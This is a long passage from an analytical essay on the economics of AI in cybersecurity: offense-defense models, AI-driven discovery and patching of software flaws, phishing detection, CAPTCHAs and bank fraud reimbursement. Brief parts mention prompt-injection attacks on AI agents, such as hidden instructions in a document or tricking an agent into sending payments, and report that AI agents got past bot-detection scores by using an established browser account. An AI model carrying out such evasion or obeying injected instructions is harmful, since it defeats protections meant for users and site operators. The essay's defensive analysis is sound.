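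Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, for simplicity, that the attacker's and defender's discoveries are unrelated, that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. They report that relaxing the first two assumptions does not change the basic pattern. If both sides use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, that favors the defender, because the attacker finds fewer flaws that the defender has missed.

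The assumption about new flaws matters more. If developers keep adding code, defenders have to find flaws faster than they appear. Defenders' long-run advantage therefore depends both on how well AI finds existing flaws and on whether it helps developers write code with fewer of them.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document. It assumes that repairs work and last, and that testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack. If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each has at least a 1 percent chance of discovery per round of testing, about 990 rounds give the defender at least a 95 percent chance of fixing them all. With 10,000 possible attacks, it takes only about 1,220 rounds. But if the system keeps accepting longer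 conversations or gains new tools, new attacks become possible. The defender will still fix each attack eventually, but there may always be others left.

Phishing doesn't fit the finite case well, because there is no fixed stock of deceptive messages to use up. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such attacks to future work, but their model of missile defense seems closer. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its missile, and a missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the target, the expected number of hits is

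Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both sides double their spending, D/A stays the same but the number of hits doubles. Similarly, if criminals send twice as many messages and the provider spends twice as much to screen them with the same accuracy, twice as many get through.

### When attackers adapt to the defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe's attacker does not respond to what the defender does. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker who does, and gives the chance of a break-in as

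q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a break-in before either side uses AI, d is how much AI the defender uses, s is how much information about attacks the defender can process, and δ is how well the defender's AI works. The attacker's AI strengthens the attack, which raises h from its starting value of 1, and makes the defender's AI less effective, which lowers δ.

Suppose q₀ is 10 percent, and δ and s are both 1. If the defender sets d to 4 and the attacker does nothing, the chance of a break-in falls to 2.2 percent. If the attacker then uses AI that triples h, the chance rises to 6.3 percent. If the same AI also halves δ, the chance returns to the original 10 percent, even though both sides have spent money.

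Defenses lose value because attackers choose what to attack. If a company is good at detecting intruders, attackers work on avoiding detection. If it is good at sorting through alerts, they trigger more alerts than it can handle. The more defenses a company installs, the more attackers gain by undermining them, so its spending encourages them to spend more. Bono proves that, under certain conditions, this race settles at one stable level of spending on each side.

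Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and find the weaknesses first, but Bono expects this to only reduce the problem. An attacker can use a new weakness immediately, while a defender needs a fix that is safe to install on every affected system, and so still faces the installation cost.

Bono also asks which side gets more out of its first unit of AI. The answer is the ratio

R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))

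Defenders have the advantage if R₀ is below 1. N is the number of surfaces, or ways in, that a defender has to watch, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. α is the strength of the attacker's AI, and δ₀ is the starting value of δ. ρ and γ both run from 0 to 1. ρ measures how thinly the defender's attention is spread as the number of surfaces grows, and γ measures how much a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others.

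The table uses invented values, with α equal to 1, δ₀s equal to 2 and ρ equal to 1.

| Surfaces | No sharing of warnings (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, a defender with 100 surfaces gives each one a hundredth of its attention. With full sharing, a warning on any surface helps on all of them. This exactly offsets the thinner attention, so the number of surfaces no longer affects the ratio.

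AI could also help defenders by lowering ρ. A fixed team of analysts has to divide its time among surfaces, so ρ is close to 1. Bono says ρ is closer to 0 if automated systems can process warnings from an additional surface at little extra cost. With ρ at 0, the ratio in the example stays at 0.5 even without sharing. AI would then replace defensive labor that grows with the number of surfaces, just as it can replace an attacker's labor that grows with the number of targets.

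Break-ins can be common even when the ratio is low. If each surface has an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one is 18 percent with ten surfaces and 87 percent with 100.

Bono derives these results for one organization and only argues that they extend to many. An organization that shares its warnings bears the cost, but most of the benefit goes to others. If sharing costs a company $1,000 and saves 5,000 companies $1 each, the company that shares gets only $1 of the $5,000 saved. So companies will probably share too little. Bono also argues that they spend too much on their own protection, because some of that spending only sends attackers to somebody else. Protection is less likely to have this effect if attackers can afford to attack everyone.

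Sharing a defense can also create a shared weakness. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study financial firms whose AI agents all run on the same underlying model. An attacker's gain from breaking into that model can grow with the number of firms while the cost stays the same. They also distinguish detection, which defenders have to keep improving as attackers get better, from removing a dangerous capability, which works against any future attacker. For example, an attacker cannot trick an AI agent into sending a payment if the agent has no ability to send payments. Their numbers are illustrative, like Bono's symbols, and nobody has fitted either theoretical model to real attacks.

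### Finding flaws first or repairing quickly

Majumdar and Chavan also model how a defender should divide spending between finding flaws before attackers do and repairing the damage faster. Theirs is a Stackelberg model, in which one side commits itself first and the other responds. The defender chooses a rate of finding flaws, m, and a rate of repair after a break-in, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how much to spend on searching. If a unit of search costs c and finds flaws at rate r, and a break-in earns the attacker v for each unit of time until the repair, the attacker gives up once

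m × μ ≥ vr/c

If AI cuts an attacker's search costs to a tenth, the defender's rate of finding flaws multiplied by the rate of repairing them has to be ten times as large to discourage the attacker. A defender whose AI doesn't help with repairs has to find flaws ten times as fast, whereas one who can speed up both equally only has to do each about 3.2 times as fast.

The defender may also decide that keeping the attacker out costs too much. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks are so cheap that the defender does best to put all additional money into repair. The attacker then breaks in 73 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent if the defender could not speed up repairs and spent money only on finding flaws. But the average break-in lasts 0.42 units of time instead of 1, and the defender's total cost, including losses, falls from 6.57 to 4.10. Majumdar and Chavan chose these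 values for illustration, not from data on real attacks, so the example shows only that faster repair can be worth more than better prevention when attacks are cheap.

In Bono's model, the attacker makes existing defenses less effective. In Majumdar and Chavan's, the attacker can only search more or less, so the defender's investments keep their value and the model is more optimistic in this respect. Their model also assumes that the attacker gains more the longer a break-in lasts. This fits a spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's email, but not a thief who copies a customer database in ten minutes, because a quick repair doesn't get the data back.

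### The cost of mistakes

Lohn's earlier paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists advantages on both sides. Attackers need only one success, can choose whom to attack and when, and don't need to be as reliable as defenders. But they have to get past every defense, and defenders outnumber them.

Reliability matters especially for AI because it makes mistakes. If 99 out of 100 AI-written emails fail and each costs four cents, the attacker pays $4 per success and can ignore the failures. A defender also bears the cost of mistakes on harmless messages, which far outnumber malicious ones.

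Suppose a company receives a million messages, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages. The detector raises about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all 100 attacks, about 99 of every 100 flagged messages are harmless. If checking a flagged message takes a person one minute at the average US wage, the company spends about $5,800, or $58 per attack, while the attacker spent $4 on all 100.

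A language model could recheck the 10,100 flagged messages for $30 to $91, at the prices Heiding and colleagues estimated. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check, about 100 false alarms are left for people to check. But a genuine, unusual message may well confuse both checks, and any attack that the second check wrongly clears gets through.

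False alarms are less of a problem for some defenses than for others. Someone looking for flaws in software can often check a report by running the program, so a false alarm wastes little time. An unusual login or a persuasive email usually can't be tested that way.

The number of false alarms depends mostly on the amount of harmless traffic, not on the number of attacks. If attacks in the example rise to 1,000, the company still gets about 10,000 false alarms, and the cost of checking falls from $58 to about $6 per attack. So for a given amount of legitimate email, checking alarms is close to a fixed cost, and a defender who has paid it can handle many more attacks.

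Making alarms cheaper to check would also let defenders set their detectors to flag more. In Lohn's example with 100,000 attackers who learn, raising the detection rate from 5 to 10 percent per attempt cuts the chance of a break-in from nearly 5 percent to about one in 100 million. But a more sensitive detector would raise more false alarms, and the cost of checking them limits how far a defender can raise the detection rate.

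## What have defenders gained from AI in practice?

AI has made it much cheaper for defenders to find software flaws and somewhat cheaper to write patches, but it has helped far less with getting those patches installed.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. Seven of 42 teams reached it in August 2025. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for using models. Its system worked unattended for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from open-source programs. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most modeled on old ones.

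According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing AI systems together found 54 of the planted flaws in the final and patched 43, or 68 percent of all those planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. In the final they also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

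DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, or a correct judgment of somebody else's report. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the second-place company, Trail of Bits, gives total spending of $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws, planted and real, that the systems patched. A single defender would pay less because the seven teams often did the same work, but one system would also have found fewer flaws than seven.

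The competition was also easier than real-world work. A system that got half its submissions wrong lost only about 6 percent of its score on a challenge, whereas a programmer loses hours reading wrong reports. The organizers also supplied test programs that gave the systems a starting point in each project. All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs. The systems found six real flaws in programs written in C, which much of the internet's basic software uses, but patched none of them.

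Building the systems was a fixed cost, and the US government and AI companies paid much of it. The teams agreed to release the systems as free software. According to a summary on daily.dev, the prize pool was $30.5 million, and one of the systems, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects.

### Two flaws in SQLite

Google's agent Big Sleep has found two flaws in SQLite, a small database program built into many other programs, and they show how much the timing of a discovery matters.

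In October 2024, Google's security research team, Project Zero (2024), reported the first of these flaws to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day. The flawed code had not yet appeared in an official release, so users did not need to install a fix.

The second flaw was in SQLite. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use it, but Techzine reports that they could not identify it. Big Sleep then found the flaw, which Google's *A summer of security* describes as known only to the attackers until then. The Hacker News (2025) notes that it affected every version before 3.50.2, so anyone who had built an older version into a product had to update it. Finding the flaw may have cost about the same both times, but installing the fix cost nothing in the first case, while an unknown number of companies had to pay for it in the second.

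### One flaw from discovery to installation

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the life of a flaw in the Chrome browser into five steps: finding it, assessing it, fixing it, releasing an update, and the user restarting the browser. One flaw had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years. An attacker who already controlled a browser tab could use it to make the rest of the browser read files on the computer.

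An agent using Google's Gemini model found it in early 2026. By March, Google had received more reports of flaws in Chrome than in all of 2025. It also automated much of the next two steps. Android Authority describes separate agents that draft a fix, criticize it and write tests. Google now scans every change to the code within 24 hours, which stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users in May.

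Google's Chrome 145 fixed the old flaw, but a computer stays exposed until someone restarts the browser, and people put that off. Administrators should remind employees to restart and eventually force them to, according to advice on Android Enterprise Community. The advice also suggests a slower release channel for highly sensitive organizations, which gives them more time to test each update but leaves them exposed for longer.

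If a forced restart takes two minutes of each employee's time, a company with 10,000 employees loses about 333 hours of work, or $11,500 at the average US wage, with every update. When the developer controls the update, adding more fixes to it hardly changes this cost. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 flaws between them, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Users got all of those fixes by updating the browser as usual.

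Later releases contained fewer fixes, with 370 in one from late July and 204 in Chrome 158, released in November (Arntz, 2026, *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*). A falling count would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that searchers eventually use up a stock of flaws, but it could also mean that Google now releases smaller updates more often.

Fixes take longer to reach users when the software is built into other companies' products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website indistinguishable from the real one. The library's developers have released a patch, but each manufacturer that used the library must add the new version to its own product, and the owner of each device must then install the update.

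### Thousands found, hundreds patched

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 software makers and other organizations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, participants had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

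Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on November 2.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the developers | 5,087 |
| The developers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The developers released a patch | 629 |

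Developers have patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the developers' request, so not every stage is a subset of the one before. There is no count of how many systems have installed the patches, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be in wide use.

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the models' findings that they checked. People do most of the remaining work. They reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. Anthropic says this checking limits the speed of the whole process. The developers then have to design a patch, which took about two weeks on average for a serious flaw.

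The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each. A project with the average number of reports would need 15 weeks if it fixed one flaw at a time and each took two weeks. Some projects presumably received far more, and volunteers maintain many of them. By May, several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing. Developers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 percent, and most were still within the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public. The share was still low five months later, at 12 percent in November, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one covers flaws of every severity and includes recent reports. The true share is probably higher than 12 percent, since some developers fix flaws without announcing it.

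In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the early figures, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The public count now partly addresses his criticism. It lists the flaws whose disclosure period has ended and includes a digital fingerprint of thousands of others, so that outsiders can later check the details against it.

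Companies that fix their own code are much faster because they don't have to persuade an outsider that a flaw is real or wait for a volunteer to have time. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Speed is especially important when source code is stolen, because the thieves can search it for flaws too. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes an investigation into stolen source code, in which a tool built by Google's security firm Mandiant found over 100 serious flaws in two days.

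### Bad reports and good ones

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. For years he complained about people reporting flaws that AI models had invented, in the hope of a reward. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. He banned them, but they could open new accounts. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards.

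Then the reports improved. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg dates the change to about March 2026 and calls the new situation "high quality chaos." The models still made mistakes. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of posts on the subject, quotes him on five flaws in curl that Mythos Preview reported as confirmed. The curl team accepted one as a security flaw, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three.

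The company AISLE, quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026), had better results. Its AI system found all twelve flaws announced in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Good reports can cost developers more than bad ones because they also require a patch. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a year, and its developers spend $100 worth of time checking each report and $2,000 worth on each patch.

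| | Real flaws | Checking | Patching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly worthless reports | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Mostly accurate reports | 94 | $10,000 | $188,000 | $198,000 |

Each repaired flaw costs about $2,100 in the second case, instead of $4,000. But whoever maintains the project pays for a benefit that goes to its users.

AI can also write the patches. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that over six months its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. If an agent cut the cost of a patch to $200, the total in the second row would fall to $28,800, more than a third of which would go to checking reports. Developers would still have to read each patch before accepting it, because a bad one would go out to every user.

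### After the patch

Anthropic's average for writing a patch is two weeks, and Moody's found that installing one takes a median of 87 days. If a patch took that long at each stage, an AI that wrote it instantly would shorten the total from about 101 days to 87, or by 14 percent.

It would help less than that suggests. Few people usually know about a flaw until the patch reveals it, so the 87 days are the more dangerous part. The two figures also come from different software, and Moody's looked only at flaws that organizations had the most reason to fix quickly.

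Defenders also have to install more patches now. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected the number it releases to keep growing. An organization can often install many fixes in one update, but a larger update changes more and is more likely to break something, and testing it takes staff time.

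### A flaw that no patch can fix

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which methods were affected or how they found the weaknesses. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop took the statement as a strong sign that a collapse of cryptography is not imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

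The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a program's code doesn't remove them, and each system has to switch to a different method. The US agency NIST has already published replacement standards, which rest on other mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days before the announcement, the US government urged organizations to adopt these standards as soon as possible. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed this call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

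Somebody has already paid the fixed costs of the discovery and the new standards, but each organization must still pay to install the standards. It has to find everywhere it uses the old methods, including in equipment it bought from others, and replace them without cutting off anyone who hasn't switched, because both ends of a connection must support the new method.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for their most critical systems. Both have some of the most capable models and knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, but still expect to need up to seven months. A hospital with equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates will probably need much longer.

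An attacker who found the same weaknesses would also pay the fixed cost once, and could then attack any system that had not switched. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so other laboratories with similar models may well do the same. But the announcement gave defenders a head start they don't usually get because, unlike a patch, it let organizations know what to install without showing attackers where to look.

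### Detecting deception

There is no equivalent of a software patch for fraud, because a trick that has failed on one person can still work on the next. Defenders have to keep checking, and the running cost depends on how many people each check protects. A model that reads an email usually protects one recipient, while a browser maker that identifies a fake bank website can block it for every user.

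In *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection*, Goldenits, König and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper way to detect phishing websites than using large commercial models. They tested 15 models small enough for an organization to run on its own computers, and had the better ones classify 1,000 websites from their code. To save computing, they cut each page to at most 5 percent of its original code. The small models were less accurate than the best commercial ones, but the researchers consider them a workable alternative for organizations that don't want to pay an outside company or send it their data.

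Half of the 1,000 sites were phishing sites, a far higher share than people encounter while browsing, so in real use a much larger share of the warnings would be false. Criminals also change their pages to avoid detection. Goldenits and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such changes reduced the accuracy of every method tested, though the accuracy of language models fell the least.

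Large companies report strong results from their own AI systems. C# Corner's *Google Launches AI Tools to Protect Chrome Users*, a repost of a Google announcement, credits AI with catching 20 times more scam websites in search results than before and with cutting scams that impersonate airline customer service by over 80 percent. Google did not estimate how much money either improvement saved, and scammers who disappeared from search results may have moved to text messages.

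The savings are easier to see when a bank stops a transfer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is one success, chosen by the company that makes the model. A test at Grab by He and Loh was more systematic, but it covered only two frauds that Grab already knew about.

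Whether an AI check on payments is worth its cost depends on the density of fraud, much as an attacker's profit depends on the density of viable targets. If each check costs k, a share f of payments is fraudulent, the average loss is L and the check stops a share s of frauds, the check pays for itself when

f × s × L > k

If one in 50,000 of a bank's large transfers is a $100,000 fraud, a model that stops half of these frauds saves an average of $1 per transfer. If each check costs ten cents, and the bank also spends ten minutes calling the customer about 1 percent of honest transfers, which adds about six cents, the total is 16 cents, well below the savings. For $50 card payments with one fraud in 1,000, the same check would still cost 16 cents but save only 2.5. Banks can therefore afford careful checks where each fraud is large, while ordinary shoppers get cheaper ones. Falling inference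 costs would extend the careful checks to smaller payments.

Defenders can also run bots that pose as victims and waste scammers' time, which raises the cost of handling replies. In the earlier example, the absurd email earned $15,000 when people handled its 100 replies at $50 each. If bots sent another 400 replies that the scammer couldn't tell from real ones, handling those would cost $20,000 and the campaign would lose $5,000. But if the scammer used a model to handle replies for 50 cents each, the 400 fake replies would cost $200, and the campaign would still earn almost $20,000. The bots therefore become less effective as scammers automate.

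### Attackers now, defenders later?

The National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, expect AI to favor attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). Attackers can use AI to combine finding a flaw, building an exploit and writing a deceptive message into fewer steps. The National Academies argue that monitoring, checking alerts and installing patches are harder to combine this way, because they involve several teams and a mistake can disrupt the organization's work. This argument fits the figures for open-source software, where models flagged tens of thousands of flaws in a year and developers patched 629.

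The National Academies think that in the longer run, defenders could use AI to examine their systems continuously, repairing flaws and watching for intruders. They give no date. This would work better the more defenders can see of their own systems, and attackers can't easily get the same view.

In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thinks that AI has so far helped defenders on balance because older automated tools were cheap to run everywhere. The most capable models need much more computing power. If that continues, defenders may not be able to afford to run them on everything they have to protect, while an attacker needs to pay only for the part they choose to attack. He adds that model mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers.

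The two forecasts depend on whether a defender's running costs grow with the number of things to protect, which varies by type of system. Google can afford to scan every change to Chrome because it pays once for all its users. Withers's argument is stronger for things specific to one organization, such as its network layout and employees' accounts. If one simulated attack costs $300 in computing, in line with Crosley's rough estimate, a company that tested its own network every week would pay $15,600 a year. A large firm could easily afford that, but a dental practice could not justify it. With the same money, an attacker could make one attempt on each of 52 companies.

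Defenders control the systems under attack, an advantage that doesn't depend on price. They can search code before anyone else sees it, as with the first SQLite flaw and the 20 or so that Google stopped in May. They can also switch off a program they no longer need, so that its flaws no longer matter. But an organization can do this only if it knows what it is running, and Equifax had lost track of one old web application.

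## Which measures would raise attackers' costs or lower defenders'?

A charge of one cent per email would make bulk spam unprofitable for a spammer who earns $0.000008 per message, but it would barely affect a fraudster whose tailored emails bring in $1.72 each. A measure's effect therefore depends on which of the attacker's costs it raises and how much each target is worth. Such measures also burden honest people, who send emails, open accounts and transfer money too.

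### Postage for email

In 1992 Dwork and Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email instead of charging the sender money. The puzzle would take some seconds to solve and almost no time to check. Ordinary users would barely notice, but a spammer would run out of computing time.

*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculates how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and spammers charged clients about 0.005 cents per email, so they had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A puzzle that took more than 4.3 seconds would keep them below that number. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and if spam became scarce the price could return to that level. The puzzle would then have to take 43 seconds.

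Spammers also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, keeping spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day by requiring almost six minutes of computing per email. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, which would take nearly six hours of computing.

Laurie and Clayton studied one day's records from a large British internet provider and found that daily limits would have blocked some legitimate email from 0.6 to 1.6 percent of customers, because many people send more than the average. Hourly limits would have affected 5 to 13 percent, because many people switch on their computer and send several emails at once.

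AI has weakened the case for computational postage. If computing costs $1 a day, postage of 43 seconds of computing per email would cost 0.05 cents, and six minutes would cost 0.4 cents. A tailored AI email costs about five cents to write and send, so postage would add between 1 and 8 percent. It would stop some bulk spam but leave most tailored phishing profitable.

A charge on phone calls has the same weakness. Suppose a call by an AI scammer costs 50 cents and a successful one earns $1,000. By Herley's condition, the scammer can profitably call everyone if more than one person in 2,000 is a viable target. A charge of ten cents per call would raise that threshold only to about one in 1,700. Restoring the threshold of one in 21 that applied when an attack took $50 of labor would require a charge of $49.50 per call, which no clinic or school could pay to call people.

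### Does a puzzle cost attackers 29,000 times as much?

Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, make a much stronger claim for a similar defense. A gateway protects sensors and other small connected devices by requiring the sender to solve a puzzle for every request, delaying its answers, mixing in decoys and padding its replies. They calculate that 10,000 attempts cost the attacker $147 and the defender half a cent, a ratio of 29,000 to 1.

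Waiting accounts for $144 of the $147. The gateway delays each reply by eight seconds, and Singh and colleagues value the attacker's time at $50 an hour. That rate might be right for a person watching the screen, but a program can wait at little or no cost. Without the cost of waiting, the attacker pays $3.20 for computing, and the ratio falls to 640 to 1.

The published sums also contain errors. Singh and colleagues' formula gives $0.32 for computing, not $3.20, and $1,444 for waiting, not $144. With the corrected figure for computing alone, the ratio is 64 to 1.

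An automated attacker needs a computer that stays on. Handling the 10,000 attempts and 3,000 decoys one at a time takes about 29 hours. At one cent an hour, the rate Singh and colleagues use for the defender's computer, this adds 29 cents, or less if the computer waits for many replies at once.

The defender's cost is also uncertain. In a test with 20 devices, Singh and colleagues put it at 82 cents instead of half a cent, which lowered their own ratio to 179 to 1. The table shows how the ratio changes with both costs.

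| What the attacker pays for | Attacker's cost | Ratio if the defender pays half a cent | Ratio if the defender pays 82 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and waiting, as published | $147 | 29,000 to 1 | 179 to 1 |
| Computing only, as published | $3.20 | 640 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Computing only, corrected | $0.32 | 64 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Corrected computing and a computer that waits | $0.61 | 122 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

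If the attacker is automated and the defender's cost is the one measured in the test, the defender pays more than the attacker. Even if attacking cost much more than defending, that would not by itself stop the attack, because attackers compare their costs with what they expect to earn, not with what the defender spends. Someone who pays 61 cents for 10,000 attempts makes a profit if those attempts yield one device worth $1.

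The delays could still help by giving the defender more time to notice an attack. But in Singh and colleagues' tests, the defense slowed an attacker who adapted to it by a factor of only 4.2, compared with 32 for one who did not. At the strictest setting, 2.7 percent of legitimate requests failed. Trusted devices can skip the puzzle if they have a digital certificate, but someone has to install it on each device.

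### The price of passing for a person

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, to stop programs from opening accounts or guessing passwords in bulk. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) found services that charged as little as $1 per thousand puzzles and had low-paid workers solve them.

They also explained why software had not replaced the workers. A program that cost $10,000 to develop and solved 30 percent of puzzles would need more than 65 million uses to become cheaper than workers who cost 50 cents per thousand puzzles solved. Websites changed their puzzles long before that, and the developer then had to pay the fixed cost again.

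An AI model can attempt a new kind of puzzle without new development, so changing the puzzle no longer imposes that cost on attackers. But the marginal cost of using a model is higher than that of human services. According to *COGNITION* (2025), GPT-5 could solve most types for less than ten cents per success, while human services charge 0.5 to 2 cents. Six harder types, such as adding up dice or clicking icons in a given order, cost 10 to 100 times more than the easy ones.

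*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents puzzles on which agents did little better even when the attacker spent far more on computing. Newer models may do better, but the bigger problem is that an attacker can still pay a person to solve them. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven solving services that charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand solves and solved visible puzzles every time.

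A visible puzzle thus costs honest users more than it costs attackers. If it takes ten seconds, it uses about 9.6 cents of an average American worker's time. An attacker who pays $3 per thousand puzzles spends 0.3 cents on each, or 1/32 as much.

Many websites have replaced puzzles with a hidden score based on the visitor's browser and history. The solving services passed Google's version only 23 percent of the time, which raises the price per success from 0.3 to 1.3 cents. But Ousat and colleagues found that AI agents passed when they used an ordinary Chrome browser with an established Google account. The same account worked for different agents, so an attacker could spread this fixed cost over many attempts. People without such a history, including those who block tracking, are more likely to fail.

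Accounts therefore need to be expensive, but their price varies widely by country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. The average price from July 2024 to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK. The researchers attribute the high prices to SIM card costs and photo ID requirements.

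In the earlier petition example, an influence operation had to approach 5,000 strangers for each extra signature. If a platform bans each account after 100 approaches, the operation needs 50 accounts per extra signature, which cost $5 at the British price and $246.50 at the Japanese price.

A national rule protects people only on some platforms. Someone can register a Facebook account in a country where registration is cheap and use it to post about politics anywhere. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, so an account meant to look local has to be registered locally. The index recorded price rises of 12 to 15 percent on both apps before elections. In 2025 the UK banned SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use to receive verification texts. ID rules take some time and privacy from everyone who buys a SIM card, and they exclude people who have no documents or need to stay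 anonymous.

### Making banks pay for fraud

Cash-out remains expensive for criminals partly because banks look for mule accounts, but a bank has less reason to look if somebody else bears the loss. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to repay eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. The sending and receiving firms split the repayment equally, up to £85,000 per claim, so a bank now loses money when its customers act as mules.

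Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compared the first year under the rule with 2023. Losses were lower by 21 percent, or £73 million a year. Victims got back 65 percent of their losses, up from 54 percent. Banks spent an extra £44 to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. They refunded about the same total as before, because they covered a larger share of smaller losses.

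The whole market changed at once, so there was no comparison group, and something else could have reduced fraud. The best evidence that the rule helped is that the banks with the most fraud improved most. The five banks that had received the most stolen money as a share of the payments they handled cut that share by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. Some of this could be chance, since a bank with an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next. Frontier Economics also could not yet measure investment scams, which victims may take more than a year to report.

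Some fraud probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, the real saving was £34 million, which is less than the banks' extra costs. That is a pessimistic assumption, and the two figures count fraud by different dates. Frontier Economics thinks its estimate of the benefit is conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising since before the rule.

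The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence that customers have become careless because banks repay them, as critics had warned, or that firms have left the market. Firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88 percent of eligible losses, and rejected 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). But only a quarter of consumers knew about the repayment rule in early 2025, so they may become less careful as more of them hear of it.

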